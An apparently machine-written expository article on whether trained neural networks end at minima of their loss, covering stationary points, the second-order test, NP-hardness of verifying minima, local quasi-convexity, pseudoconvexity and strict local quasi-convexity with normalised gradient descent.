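# Local quasi-convexity and the claim that trained neural networks sit at minima of their loss

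## What it means to say that training has found a minimum

A neural network computes its output from an input and a set of adjustable numbers, the weights. Training changes the weights to bring the outputs on a fixed set of examples, the training set, close to the right answers. The loss measures the remaining error. Because the examples are fixed, the loss depends only on the weights, and it can be pictured as a landscape where each setting of the weights is a place and the loss is the height there. Writers on deep learning often say that training ends at a minimum of this landscape. Some justify this by assuming that the loss is "locally quasi-convex", which means roughly that, near the point in question, the places at or below any given height form a convex set, one without dents or gaps. Some such assumption is necessary because a point where the gradient is zero is not always a minimum.

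### Loss, gradient and Hessian

A common loss is the mean squared error. If a network with weights w turns the input xᵢ into f(xᵢ; w), and the right answer is yᵢ, then over n examples

L(w) = (1/n) Σᵢ (f(xᵢ; w) − yᵢ)².

A network with two weights in a row, f(x) = w₂w₁x, shows most of what matters here. With one training example, x = 1 and y = 1, its loss is (w₁w₂ − 1)², which is zero wherever w₁w₂ = 1.

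The gradient ∇L(w) lists the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. It points in the direction of steepest increase, so gradient descent steps in the opposite direction, repeatedly replacing w with w − η∇L(w), where the learning rate η is a small positive number. Computing the full gradient on a large training set takes a lot of computation, so practitioners mostly use stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient at each step from a small random batch of examples, called a minibatch. Plain gradient descent leaves the weights unchanged exactly where the gradient is zero, but the minibatch version may keep changing them even there. For instance, if the losses on two examples are (w − 1)² and (w + 1)², the average loss has its minimum at w = 0, but a step computed from either example alone moves the weight away from 0.

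The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Where the gradient is zero, a small step d changes the loss by about ½dᵀHd. Each eigenvalue of H is the curvature along its eigenvector. The loss curves upwards in that direction if the eigenvalue is positive and downwards if it is negative. If the eigenvalue is zero, the shape of the loss in that direction depends on third and higher derivatives.

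### Stationary points and the second-order test

A stationary point, or critical point, is a setting of the weights at which the gradient is zero. Ahmadi and Zhang (2020), in *Complexity Aspects of Local Minima and Related Notions*, define a local minimum of a function f as a point x such that, for some ε > 0, f(x) ≤ f(y) for every y within distance ε of x. At a global minimum, the inequality holds for every y. A saddle is a stationary point with both lower and higher values of f arbitrarily close by. It is strict if its Hessian has a negative eigenvalue and non-strict otherwise. Any stationary point whose Hessian has a zero eigenvalue is degenerate.

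Each of these functions has a zero gradient at the origin:

| Function | Hessian eigenvalues at the origin | Type of point |
|---|---|---|
| x² + y² | 2 and 2 | local and global minimum |
| x² − y² | 2 and −2 | strict saddle |
| x³ | 0 | non-strict saddle, degenerate |
| x³ + y² | 0 and 2 | non-strict saddle, degenerate |
| x⁴/4 | 0 | local and global minimum, degenerate |

*A Geometric Characterization of the Stationary Plateau for Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) proves that the loss of a two-layer network has a local maximum only where the loss is constant throughout some neighbourhood. Any such point is also a local minimum, so for these networks we only need to tell minima from saddles.

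The second-order test classifies a critical point by the signs of the Hessian's eigenvalues. If all are positive, the point is a local minimum. If any is negative, it is not. If none is negative but at least one is zero, the test is inconclusive. For example, x³ and x⁴/4 have the same Hessian at the origin, but only x⁴/4 has a minimum there. The function x³ + y² is easier to misread because its eigenvalues at the origin, 0 and 2, suggest a valley with a level floor. The origin is not a minimum, though, because the function falls along the floor as x decreases from 0, reaching −0.001 at (−0.1, 0).

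For polynomials of degree three, Ahmadi and Zhang found a third condition that settles whether a point is a local minimum: the gradient of the cubic part must vanish along every direction in which the Hessian is zero. For x³ + y² that direction is the x-axis, and the gradient of x³ at (1, 0) is (3, 0), so the origin fails the condition. Checking along straight lines is not enough in general. One of their examples, y² − x²y, at first rises or stays level along every straight line out of the origin, but on the parabola y = x²/2 it equals −x⁴/4, which is negative on both sides of the origin. From degree four upwards, the third condition no longer determines whether a point is a minimum. For example, x⁴ + (x² + y)² has a minimum at the origin but fails the condition.

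Neural networks often fall into the undecided case. For the two-weight loss (w₁w₂ − 1)², the Hessian at (1, 1) has eigenvalues 4 and 0. The zero appears because the loss is constant along the curve w₁w₂ = 1, which also makes every other global minimum degenerate. The origin is a strict saddle, with eigenvalues 2 and −2. Adding a third weight, so that the loss becomes (w₁w₂w₃ − 1)², makes every entry of the Hessian at the origin zero and turns the origin into a non-strict saddle. Wendin and Altafini (2025), in *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks*, survey the family that includes these examples, networks that only multiply by weights from layer to layer. Under their assumptions, no critical point is isolated, the Hessian always has a zero eigenvalue, and both kinds of saddle occur. For modern over-parameterised networks, which have more weights than they need to fit the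 training data, *A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) describes the Hessian as "almost always rank deficient", meaning that it has zero eigenvalues. In such networks the test can still identify a strict saddle, but it will seldom confirm a minimum.

### How hard the general question is

No efficient test is likely to cover every undecided case. Murty and Kabadi (1987), in *Some NP-Complete Problems in Quadratic and Nonlinear Programming*, took a square symmetric matrix D of integers and formed the polynomial

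h(u) = Σᵢⱼ dᵢⱼuᵢ²uⱼ².

The function f(u) = Σᵢⱼ Dᵢⱼuᵢ²uⱼ² has zero gradient and zero Hessian at u = 0. Substituting xᵢ = uᵢ² shows that the origin is a local minimum exactly when xᵀDx ≥ 0 for every x with no negative entries. Murty and Kabadi proved that checking this condition can encode the subset sum problem, which asks whether some of the integers in a list add up to a given total. An efficient algorithm for subset sum would yield one for every problem in the class NP. Deciding whether a stationary point is a local minimum is therefore NP-hard, so no method can do it in polynomial time for all functions unless P = NP. Ahmadi and Zhang showed that the problem can be solved in polynomial time for polynomials of degree up to three, but is NP-hard from degree four, even when the coefficients are small.

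Reading "NP-hard" as "needs exponential time" relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which an OpenAI model refuted in October 2026. The refutation does not show that P = NP, and it has no practical effect because, as Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, the new algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses.

This kind of hardness concerns the worst case, so a particular trained network may still be easy to classify, but network losses as a class are not exempt. Many networks use ReLU units, which output the larger of their input and zero and so put kinks into the loss. The gradient does not exist at a kink. The function |x| has its minimum at one, and its slope has size 1 everywhere else, so the gradient does not shrink near the minimum. Theorists therefore use other conditions, of differing strength, in place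 of "the gradient is zero". A point is Clarke stationary if some weighted average of the nearby slopes is zero, which is true of both the bottom of |x| and the peak of −|x|. A point is Fréchet stationary if no direction leads downhill to first order, which excludes the peak. Tian and So (2023), in *Testing Stationarity Concepts for ReLU Networks*, proved that for piecewise linear functions even the Fréchet test is intractable in the worst case. Ye (2026), in *Parameterized Complexity of Stationarity Testing for Piecewise-Affine Functions and Shallow CNN Losses*, obtained related hardness results for the training losses of a family of shallow ReLU networks. With smooth units the first-order check is easy, and the difficulty lies only in determining what kind of stationary point it is.

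*Efficiently testing local optimality and escaping saddles for ReLU networks* (2018) concludes from such hardness results that the weights at the end of training are "not necessarily global or even local minima". This is a sound warning, but the hardness of checking for minima does not establish it. Ahmadi and Zhang point out that an algorithm might efficiently find particular minima that are easy to certify, even if no efficient test works for every point. *The Complexity of Finding Local Optima in Contrastive Learning* (2025) gives evidence that no efficient algorithm finds local optima in general for contrastive learning, which trains a model to place similar items close together. The results on checking and on finding both concern the worst case, so one could still defend the claim that training ends at a minimum by pointing to something special about the loss or the training method.

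### The inference and its premises

The claim is older than deep learning. Murty and Kabadi complained in 1987 that many textbooks gave readers the impression that algorithms for nonconvex problems converge to a local minimum, an impression that "could be quite erroneous". The full argument for neural networks is as follows.

1. Training has reached a stationary point of the loss.
2. Either the loss has a shape near that point that excludes stationary points other than minima, or the training method avoids them.
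3. Therefore the point is a minimum.

The conclusion follows if the premises hold, so any doubt has to fall on one of them.

Premise 1 does not follow just because the loss has stopped falling or the gradient is small. The function log(1 + e^(−w)), a standard classification loss for a single example, keeps falling as w grows. At w = 20 its slope is only about two billionths in magnitude, but it has no stationary point. Training can also slow down on its way past a saddle. Wendin and Altafini note that non-strict saddles often come with plateaus, where training may slow so much that it stops prematurely.

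The first half of premise 2 is an assumption about the shape of the loss. Network losses are not convex, so the premise cannot rely on the fact that every stationary point of a convex function is a global minimum. Quasi-convexity near the point is a weaker candidate. Other researchers have proved a suitable property for part of the weight space instead of assuming it. Milne, in *Piecewise Strong Convexity of Neural Networks*, studied ReLU networks with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and identified an open set of weights in which every stationary point where the penalised loss is differentiable is a local minimum. *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* (2026) proves for the squared loss that every stationary point outside an exceptional set of weights is a global minimum. To use either theorem, one must still show that training ends in the region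 it covers.

The second half of premise 2 is about the method. *Critical Point-Finding Methods Reveal Gradient-Flat Regions of Deep Network Losses* (Frye, Simon and colleagues, 2020) reports the usual form of the argument, that gradient descent almost surely converges only to critical points of index 0, where the Hessian has no negative eigenvalue. Local minima have index 0, but so do non-strict saddles. At the strict saddle of x² − y², which is the origin, each step of gradient descent multiplies y by 1 + 2η, so a run can converge there only if it starts with y exactly zero. The origin is a non-strict saddle of x³ + y², where a step takes x to x − 3ηx². If x starts between 0 and 1/(3η), it stays positive and shrinks towards zero, and for η below 1 y shrinks to zero as well, so gradient descent converges to the saddle from a whole region of starting points. To conclude that training finds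 a minimum because it avoids strict saddles, we must therefore also assume that the loss has no non-strict saddles, or that training avoids those too.

### Local or global, training data or new data

"Minimum" in the conclusion may mean a local or a global minimum, and the two claims need different support. The function 3x⁴ − 4x³ − 12x² has a local minimum of −5 at x = −1 and a global minimum of −32 at x = 2. Gradient descent started near −1 with small steps converges to −1. A shape condition that holds only in a small ball around −1 cannot show whether the function has a lower minimum elsewhere.

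Sometimes the value of the loss is enough to establish that training has found a minimum. The squared loss is never negative, so weights at which it is exactly zero are a global minimum, whatever the Hessian is and however training reached them. A loss near zero is not enough. Just off the curve w₁w₂ = 1, the two-weight loss is tiny but its gradient is not zero, so points there are close to optimal in value but are not even local minima. The classification loss above never reaches zero, so this argument does not apply to it.

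Both kinds of minimum concern the training loss. The loss on new examples is a different function of the same weights, with its own stationary points, and a network that has memorised its training set can be at a global minimum of the training loss and still perform badly on new examples. For this reason, practitioners often use early stopping, which means halting training when the loss on held-out examples begins to rise. At that point the training loss is usually still falling and its gradient is not zero, in which case premise 1 is false by design.

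## Quasi-convexity near a point and what it rules out

A function is convex if the straight line joining any two points of its graph never dips below the graph. Quasi-convexity, one of the oldest weaker conditions, requires only that the function never rise above the higher of its two end values on the straight path between any two points. A quasi-convex function may be concave in places, as log(1 + x²) is where |x| > 1, but it cannot rise and then fall along a straight path.

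### Three ways to state the condition

The sublevel set of a function L at height c consists of every point w with L(w) ≤ c. L is quasi-convex if all its sublevel sets are convex, so that each one contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points. In symbols, for all v and w and every t between 0 and 1,

L((1 − t)v + tw) ≤ max{L(v), L(w)}.

If L is differentiable, an equivalent condition uses the gradient:

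if L(v) ≤ L(w), then ∇L(w) · (v − w) ≤ 0.

The downhill direction −∇L(w) therefore makes an angle of at most 90° with the direction from w to any point v where L(v) ≤ L(w). Bao and Nam (2025), in *First-Order Characterizations of Strong Quasiconvexity and a Quasimonotonicity Gap*, credit this inequality to Arrow and Enthoven and prove that it is equivalent to quasi-convexity on any open convex set. If L is quasi-convex and L(v) ≤ L(w), then L stays at or below L(w) all the way from w to v, so its slope at w towards v cannot be positive. Conversely, suppose L is not quasi-convex, so that it rises above both end values somewhere between two points v and w. At some point on the way up from v, L is higher than at w and still increasing towards w, which violates the inequality.

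The third condition concerns curvature. For a twice differentiable L with Hessian H,

if ∇L(w) · d = 0, then dᵀH(w)d ≥ 0.

Directions orthogonal to the gradient are tangent to the contour through w, and negative curvature in one of them makes the sublevel set non-convex near w. At a stationary point every direction is orthogonal to the gradient, so the condition means that the Hessian has no negative eigenvalue.

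Every quasi-convex function meets the curvature condition, but so do some other functions, such as −x⁴. Its gradient is zero only at 0, where its second derivative is also zero, so the condition holds everywhere. But −x⁴ is not quasi-convex, because the points where −x⁴ ≤ −1 form two separate half-lines. *A second-order operator for horizontal quasiconvexity in the Heisenberg group* (2023) reports that Barron, Goebel and Jensen showed the condition does imply quasi-convexity if the inequality is strict or the function has no local maximum.

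L is quasi-convex near p if, for some radius r > 0, its restriction to the ball of radius r around p has convex sublevel sets. A ball is convex, so everything above also applies to this restriction. A function can be quasi-convex near some points and not others. *NP-hardness of Deciding Convexity of Quartic Polynomials and Related Problems* (2010) shows that a quadratic function is quasi-convex on the whole space only if it is convex, so x² − y² is not quasi-convex on the whole plane. Within distance ½ of (0, 1), however, each of its sublevel sets is the part of the ball on or above a curve y = √(x² + k) with k ≥ 0, which is convex. The function is not quasi-convex near (1, 0), because for any small s ≠ 0 the points (√(1 + s²), s) and (√(1 + s²), −s) both have value 1, but their midpoint has value 1 + s².

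### The midpoint argument

Suppose that L is quasi-convex on a ball around p, and that the loss falls in both directions from p along some line with direction d. Then for some small t > 0, the points a = p + td and b = p − td lie in the ball and have lower loss than p. Let c be the larger of L(a) and L(b). Both points belong to the sublevel set at height c, which is convex and so contains their midpoint, p. Therefore L(p) ≤ c, which contradicts c < L(p).

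A loss cannot be quasi-convex near a strict saddle, because it falls in both directions along an eigenvector of the Hessian with a negative eigenvalue. For example, in the two-weight network with loss (w₁w₂ − 1)², the origin has loss 1, while (t, t) and (−t, −t) have loss (t² − 1)², which is below 1 for small nonzero t. The origin is halfway between these two points, so the loss is not quasi-convex on any ball around the origin.

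The argument also works with more than two points, because a convex set contains every average of its members. If L is quasi-convex near p, then p cannot be an average of points in the ball with lower loss. This also rules out some non-strict saddles, such as the origin for the three-weight loss (w₁w₂w₃ − 1)². Along any straight line through the origin, this loss falls in at most one direction, so no pair of opposite points contradicts quasi-convexity. But the origin is the average of the four points (t, t, t), (t, −t, −t), (−t, t, −t) and (−t, −t, t), and for small t > 0 each has a loss of (t³ − 1)², which is less than the loss of 1 at the origin.

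### Why the point may still not be a minimum

The sublevel sets of x³ are half-lines, so the function is quasi-convex on the whole line and therefore on every ball. But its stationary point at 0 is not a minimum. The midpoint argument does not apply there because x³ is negative on one side of 0 and positive on the other.

The inference fails because the gradient inequality reduces to 0 ≤ 0 at a stationary point, so it does not rule out lower points. *Broximal Alignment for Global Non-Convex Optimization* (Gruntkowska, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares ten classes of function used in optimisation theory and lists quasi-convex functions among those that can have stationary points other than global minima.

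It is tempting to build a more network-like counterexample by adding a direction that curves upwards, as in x³ + y². That function also has a stationary point at the origin that is not a minimum, but it is not quasi-convex there. For any s, the point (−s², s³) has value −s⁶ + s⁶ = 0, the same as the origin. Their midpoint, (−s²/2, s³/2), has value

−s⁶/8 + s⁶/4 = s⁶/8,

which is positive. Since s can be as small as we like, this happens in every ball around the origin. On the whole plane, the 2010 NP-hardness paper gives a general reason: a polynomial of odd degree is quasi-convex only if it is a monotonic function of a single linear combination of its variables. As a function of two variables, x³ has this form, with y making no difference, but x³ + y² does not.

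### Premises that complete the step

The usual extra premise is that the Hessian at p is invertible, meaning it has no zero eigenvalues. Quasi-convexity near p rules out negative eigenvalues, so all the eigenvalues are positive, and p is a local minimum by the second-order test. Over-parameterised networks seldom meet this premise because their Hessians nearly always have zero eigenvalues.

A much weaker premise is enough, however. Suppose that L is quasi-convex on a ball around a stationary point p, that it has a Hessian H at p, and that some point q in the ball has lower loss than p. By continuity, every point u in some small ball around q also has lower loss than p. By quasi-convexity, the loss on the segment from p to each such u is at most L(p), so the curvature at p in the direction u − p cannot be positive. It cannot be negative either, by the midpoint argument, so it is zero in an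 open set of directions. Since dᵀHd is a polynomial in d, it can vanish on an open set only if it vanishes everywhere, and so H is the zero matrix.

It follows that if L is quasi-convex near p, its gradient at p is zero, and its Hessian there has at least one non-zero eigenvalue, then p is the lowest point in the ball. This gives a second proof that x³ + y² is not quasi-convex near the origin, where its gradient is zero and its Hessian has eigenvalues 0 and 2, but the point is not a minimum. If a smooth loss is quasi-convex near a zero-gradient point that is not a minimum, as x³ is near the origin, its Hessian at that point must be zero. The step from quasi-convexity to a minimum is therefore nearly sound, and the assumption of quasi-convexity is more open to doubt. ReLU networks need separate treatment at kinks, where second derivatives do not exist.

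**Pseudoconvexity.** Mangasarian (1965), in *Pseudo-Convex Functions*, introduced a condition that deals with stationary points directly. A differentiable function L is pseudoconvex if

∇L(w) · (v − w) ≥ 0 implies L(v) ≥ L(w).

A loss is pseudoconvex at a point w if, whenever its slope at w towards another point v is zero or positive, the loss at v is no lower than at w. At a stationary point the slope is zero towards every v, so the point is a global minimum. If the condition holds only on a ball, the point is guaranteed to be a minimum only within that ball. Mangasarian gave x + x³ as an example of a pseudoconvex function that is not convex. Its slope, 1 + 3x², is never zero. By contrast, x³ fails the condition at 0, because its slope there is zero but its value is lower at every negative x.

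The guarantee applies only where the gradient is exactly zero. The classification loss log(1 + e^(−w)) is also pseudoconvex, and its gradient approaches zero as w grows, but the loss has no minimum.

**No stationary points except minima.** One can also assume that the region's only stationary points are minima. For a quasi-convex function, this is equivalent to assuming pseudoconvexity. Ivanov's *Characterizations of Pseudoconvex Functions* (2018) proves that a function is pseudoconvex exactly when it is quasi-convex and all its stationary points are global minima. *Optimality conditions with cone-generalized convex vector functions* (2014) credits this result, for differentiable functions, to Crouzeix and Ferland. Along any straight line, a pseudoconvex function falls, then stays level at its lowest value on that line, then rises, though one or two of these parts may be missing. It never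 flattens momentarily on the way down, as x³ does at 0 when x decreases.

Explicitly ruling out stationary points in the ball that aren't minima makes the inference valid but gives it little content. The stationary point p is then a minimum by assumption, and the argument doesn't need quasi-convexity. A writer who relies on this assumption, or on pseudoconvexity, needs independent evidence that the loss satisfies it. The Hessian premise is more informative because a researcher can check it at p itself.

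**Strong quasi-convexity.** Another way to exclude the x³ case is to strengthen the inequality that defines quasi-convexity. Bao and Nam study functions for which, with some σ > 0,

L((1 − t)v + tw) ≤ max{L(v), L(w)} − (σ/2)t(1 − t)‖v − w‖².

The extra term requires the function between two points to lie below its value at the higher end, by an amount that grows with the distance between the ends. Bao and Nam prove that this is equivalent to a stronger gradient inequality: if L(v) ≤ L(w), then ∇L(w) · (v − w) ≤ −(σ/2)‖v − w‖². If w is a stationary point, the left side is zero, so the inequality fails for every v other than w. Every other point in the region therefore has a higher loss than w, which makes w the only minimum there.

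Setting t = ½ and v = p, where p is that minimum, also shows how fast the loss must rise around p. The loss at the midpoint is at least L(p), so L(w) ≥ L(p) + (σ/8)‖w − p‖². This bound rules out a curve of minima. The two-weight loss is zero all along the curve w₁w₂ = 1, so it cannot be strongly quasi-convex near any of its global minima.

### When local minima are global

Quasi-convex functions are reputed to have no bad local minima, which is nearly right. A local minimum that is not global can occur only where the function is constant along a segment starting at that minimum. To see why, suppose that p is a local minimum of L and that L(q) < L(p) for some point q. By quasi-convexity, L is at most L(p) along the segment from p to q. Near p, L is also at least L(p), because p is a local minimum. L is therefore constant on the first part of the segment.

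For example, let s(x) equal x³ for x < 0, zero from 0 to 1, and (x − 1)³ for x > 1. This function never decreases as x grows, so it is quasi-convex. Every point strictly between 0 and 1 is a local minimum, but all negative x give lower values. If a local minimum of a quasi-convex function is strict, meaning lower than every other point nearby, it has no level stretch next to it and so must be global.

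"Global" here means lowest in the region where the function is quasi-convex. If that region is only a ball around the end point of a training run, weights outside the ball may still have lower loss.

These results concern points already known to be local minima, so they do not help with an inflection. An inflection may be harmless to a method that does not rely on gradients. Gruntkowska and colleagues analyse a procedure that repeatedly moves to the lowest point within a fixed distance. They prove that it reaches a global minimum in finitely many steps if one exists and if, between any two distinct points, the function stays strictly below the higher of its values at those points. If the procedure is at an x³-like inflection on the way down such a function, the lowest point within that distance lies beyond the inflection. They treat the procedure as a theoretical tool, since finding that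 lowest point is generally intractable.

### What "strictly quasi-convex" means

The word "strictly" hides three different conditions.

- Mangasarian uses it for functions where, if v is lower than w, every point strictly between them is lower than w. Newer work, including Ivanov's, calls this "semistrictly quasiconvex".
- Gruntkowska and colleagues require the function to lie strictly below the higher end value between any two distinct points, including two at the same height.
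- Hazan, Levy and Shalev-Shwartz (2014), in *Beyond Convexity*, use it for a quasi-convex function whose gradient vanishes only at global minima.

The table shows how the three conditions apply to x³, the shelf function s(x) above, and a flat-bottomed valley that equals zero for |x| ≤ 1 and (|x| − 1)² elsewhere.

| Function | Strictly below the higher end, if the ends differ in height | Strictly below the higher end, for any two distinct points | Gradient zero only at global minima |
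|---|---|---|---|
| x³ | yes | yes | no |
| valley with a level floor | yes | no | yes |
| shelf s(x) | no | no | no |

Mangasarian's condition makes every local minimum global because it excludes flat stretches above the lowest value. It does not make every stationary point a minimum, as Mangasarian showed with x³. Of the three definitions of strict quasi-convexity, only that of Hazan and colleagues lets us infer a minimum from a zero gradient, because it explicitly excludes zero gradients anywhere else. They can therefore be cited for the claim that strictly quasi-convex losses have no stationary points other than minima, but the claim does not carry over to losses that are strictly quasi-convex in either of the other senses. Their "strict local quasi-convexity" (SLQC) is a different condition, which compares a point with a chosen target and does not require convex sublevel sets.

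Local quasi-convexity can also be approximate. *Generalization and Stability of Interpolating Neural Networks with Minimal Width* (2023) proves a "generalized local quasi-convexity" property for neural-network losses, in which the loss between two settings of the weights can be up to τ times the higher of their two losses, for some τ greater than 1. The paper uses this property to control the loss along a path, but the property does not support the midpoint argument. If L(p) = 1 and the points on either side of p have loss 0.999, a τ of 1.01 allows p to have a higher loss than both, so strict saddles can satisfy the property.

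### A test that can refute quasi-convexity

The midpoint argument does not rely on p being a stationary point, so it can refute quasi-convexity using the Hessian at any point w, including one in the middle of a training run.

Suppose that the Hessian at w has two negative eigenvalues, λ₁ and λ₂, with orthogonal unit eigenvectors u₁ and u₂. Every combination d = au₁ + bu₂, with a and b not both zero, has negative curvature, because

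dᵀHd = λ₁a² + λ₂b² < 0.

Requiring d to be orthogonal to the gradient gives one linear equation in a and b, so it has a solution in which they are not both zero. In that direction the slope is zero and the curvature is negative, so the loss falls both ways from w, and w is the midpoint of two points with lower loss. Two negative eigenvalues at w therefore show that the loss is not quasi-convex on any ball around w.

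A single negative eigenvalue of the Hessian may not rule out quasi-convexity near a point. The Hessian of x² − y² has eigenvalues 2 and −2 everywhere, yet the function is quasi-convex near (0, 1), because the negative curvature there lies along the gradient. Near (1, 0) the negative curvature lies along the contour, and quasi-convexity fails. So where the gradient is nonzero and the Hessian has one negative eigenvalue, one must check the curvature orthogonal to the gradient. At a stationary point the gradient is zero, so negative curvature in any direction rules out quasi-convexity, and one negative eigenvalue is enough.

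The three-weight network illustrates how the test works away from a stationary point. At (−0.1, −0.1, −0.1), the Hessian of (w₁w₂w₃ − 1)² has eigenvalues of about 0.40, −0.20 and −0.20. One direction the test finds is (1, −1, 0). Moving along it to (−0.1 + s, −0.1 − s, −0.1) changes the product of the weights from −0.001 to −0.001 + 0.1s². For small s of either sign, this brings the product closer to the target of 1 and lowers the loss.

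If the Hessian of the loss has two negative eigenvalues at the final weights p, the loss is not quasi-convex on any ball around p. Finding two negative eigenvalues at an earlier point w rules out quasi-convexity only on balls around p that contain w, so the loss may still be quasi-convex on a smaller ball.

Passing the test does not prove quasi-convexity, because the curvature condition it rests on is not sufficient, as in the example of −x⁴. A test that settles every case is probably impractical. The 2010 NP-hardness paper proves that deciding whether a polynomial is quasi-convex on the whole space takes polynomial time for any fixed odd degree but is NP-hard for degree four, the degree of even the two-weight loss.

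The test depends on the number of negative eigenvalues, not their size. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that the Hessian showed "only a small amount of local non-convexity throughout training", but even that refutes quasi-convexity if it includes two negative eigenvalues. One response is to loosen the curvature condition. For the functions that *Weak Quasi-Convexity* (2026) calls ρ-weakly quasi-convex, it becomes dᵀHd ≥ −ρ‖d‖² for directions d orthogonal to the gradient. This allows slightly negative eigenvalues, but it also allows a strict saddle whose negative eigenvalues are no lower than −ρ.

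## Quasi-convexity relative to a target point, and related conditions

Convex sublevel sets constrain the loss between every pair of points in a region. Gradient descent can approach a particular minimum z under a weaker condition, that the downhill direction at each point on its path leads closer to z. Optimisation theorists have built several conditions on this idea. Some compare the direction of the gradient with the direction to a target, others compare the gradient's size with how far the loss is above its minimum, and many allow non-convex sublevel sets.

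### Strict local quasi-convexity

Hazan and colleagues define SLQC at a single point w, relative to a target z and two positive numbers, ε and κ. The loss L is (ε, κ, z)-SLQC at w if at least one of these clauses holds:

- **Tolerance clause:** L(w) − L(z) ≤ ε.
- **Direction clause:** ∇L(w) is not zero, and ∇L(w) · (y − w) ≤ 0 for every y within distance ε/κ of z.

The target z is usually a global minimum, and ε is the acceptable excess loss. The number κ converts loss into distance, giving a ball of radius ε/κ around z. The downhill direction at w must make an angle of at most 90° with the direction from w to every point in that ball.

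A bound on the slope of the loss can serve as κ. Suppose that L is quasi-convex, that its gradient vanishes only at global minima, and that its slope never exceeds G. Then every point within ε/G of z has a loss of at most L(z) + ε. If L(w) > L(z) + ε, this whole ball lies in the sublevel set of w, and the gradient inequality for quasi-convex functions gives the direction clause with κ = G.

"Local" here means that the definition applies to one point w at a time. The word is misleading because w may be far from z.

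We can replace the ball in the direction clause by its least favourable point. Among all y in the ball, the product ∇L(w) · y is largest at y = z + (ε/κ)∇L(w)/‖∇L(w)‖, and putting this y into the clause gives

∇L(w) · (w − z) ≥ (ε/κ)‖∇L(w)‖.

Sypherd, Diaz and colleagues (2019), in *A Tunable Loss Function for Robust Classification*, prove that the two forms are equivalent when w lies outside the ball. Dividing by both lengths turns the inequality into a bound on the angle φ between the gradient and the direction from z to w:

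cos φ ≥ ε / (κ‖w − z‖).

If ε/κ is 0.1, the angle can be up to about 84° at distance 1 from the target and up to about 89.4° at distance 10. Far from the target, the downhill direction therefore only has to point slightly toward it. A cosine cannot exceed 1, so the direction clause never holds at points strictly inside the ball, and a loss that is SLQC at such a point must be within ε of L(z) there.

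### A sum of two sigmoids

The sigmoid σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) rises from 0 to 1 as x increases. Hazan and colleagues use the function

F(x, y) = σ(x) + σ(y)

on the square where both coordinates run from −10 to 10. It has its lowest value at the corner z = (−10, −10) and no other local minimum, yet it is not quasi-convex. At (log 16, −log 4) and at its mirror image (−log 4, log 16), F equals 16/17 + 1/5, or about 1.14. Their midpoint is (log 2, log 2), where F equals 2/3 + 2/3 = 4/3. The sublevel set at height 1.2 contains both points but not the midpoint.

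Both components of the gradient are positive everywhere, and no point of the square lies to the left of z or below it, so the product ∇F(w) · (w − z) is positive at every w except z. Hazan and colleagues show that it is also large enough for the condition to hold throughout the ball around z, which makes F (ε, 1, z)-SLQC at every point of the square for 0 < ε ≤ 1. At the midpoint, the gradient is (2/9, 2/9), so the downhill direction points straight at the corner z. F is not quasi-convex because it has a hump between the two outer points, but it decreases along the straight line from any point to z.

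### What SLQC implies at a stationary point

The direction clause requires a non-zero gradient, so at a stationary point the tolerance clause must hold. The loss there is at most L(z) + ε. If z is a global minimum, the stationary point is nearly optimal in value, but it may still be a saddle. For instance,

x² + 0.01(y² − 1)²

has global minima of 0 at (0, 1) and (0, −1), with a strict saddle between them at the origin, where the Hessian has eigenvalues 2 and −0.04. With z = (0, 1), ε = 0.02 and κ = 1, this function is SLQC at every point of the plane. The saddle has a loss of 0.01, which is within the tolerance, so its zero gradient does not violate the definition. As Sypherd and colleagues note, several local minima may lie in the same band.

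SLQC with a fixed ε therefore supports the claim that a stationary point has close to the lowest loss, but not that it is a minimum. The second claim follows if the loss is SLQC for every ε > 0, because the loss at any stationary point is then at most L(z) + ε for every ε > 0, and so no higher than L(z).

### Convergence of normalised gradient descent

Ordinary gradient descent takes steps proportional to the size of the gradient, which makes them tiny on a plateau and huge on a cliff. SLQC restricts only the direction of the gradient. Hazan and colleagues therefore use normalised gradient descent, which moves a fixed distance η at every step:

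wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − ηuₜ, where uₜ = ∇L(wₜ)/‖∇L(wₜ)‖.

Suppose that z is a global minimum, that L is (ε, κ, z)-SLQC at every point, and that the run starts at distance D from z. Hazan and colleagues prove that with η = ε/κ the method comes within ε of the lowest loss after at most about κ²D²/ε² steps. The proof tracks the distance to z instead of the loss. Expanding the square gives

‖wₜ₊₁ − z‖² = ‖wₜ − z‖² − 2ηuₜ · (wₜ − z) + η².

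If the gradient vanishes at wₜ, the tolerance clause holds, so the loss is already within ε of its lowest value. If the loss is more than ε above its lowest value, the direction clause gives uₜ · (wₜ − z) ≥ ε/κ. With η = ε/κ, the last two terms add up to at most −2ε²/κ² + ε²/κ² = −ε²/κ², so each such step lowers the squared distance by at least ε²/κ². The squared distance starts at D² and cannot become negative, so there can be at most κ²D²/ε² such steps.

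With κ = 1, D = 10 and ε = 0.1, the bound is 10,000 steps of length 0.1. The bound applies to the best point visited, since the loss may rise on some steps and the method may leave the band after entering it. If the loss is strictly quasi-convex in Hazan and colleagues' sense and its gradient changes at a rate of at most β near z, the bound improves to βD²/(2ε). The SLQC proof uses the condition only at the points visited, so the bound still holds if the loss violates the condition elsewhere.

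Minibatches cause a difficulty for normalised gradient descent that ordinary stochastic gradient descent does not have. Hazan and colleagues construct a one-dimensional problem to show this. For ε = 0.1, nine examples in ten have the loss −0.05x and one in ten has the loss 0.95·max(x + 3, 0), so the average loss is lowest at x = −3. Above that point, 81% of batches of two contain only the common kind of example, and each of these moves x a full step in the wrong direction. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent moves the right way on average because the rare gradient is 19 times as large as the common one, but normalising removes this difference. Starting from x = 0, the normalised method has less than one chance in 100,000 of ever coming within ε of the lowest loss. The convergence proof for minibatches therefore requires batches of order 1/ε² and assumes that the average loss on each batch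 is, with high probability, SLQC relative to the same target.

### Models proved to satisfy SLQC

Hazan and colleagues prove SLQC for a single sigmoid unit, which maps an input x to σ(w · x). They assume that every training input has length at most 1 and that some weights w*, of length at most W, reproduce every training label exactly. Under these assumptions, the mean squared error is (ε, e^W, w*)-SLQC at every w of length at most W, for every ε > 0.

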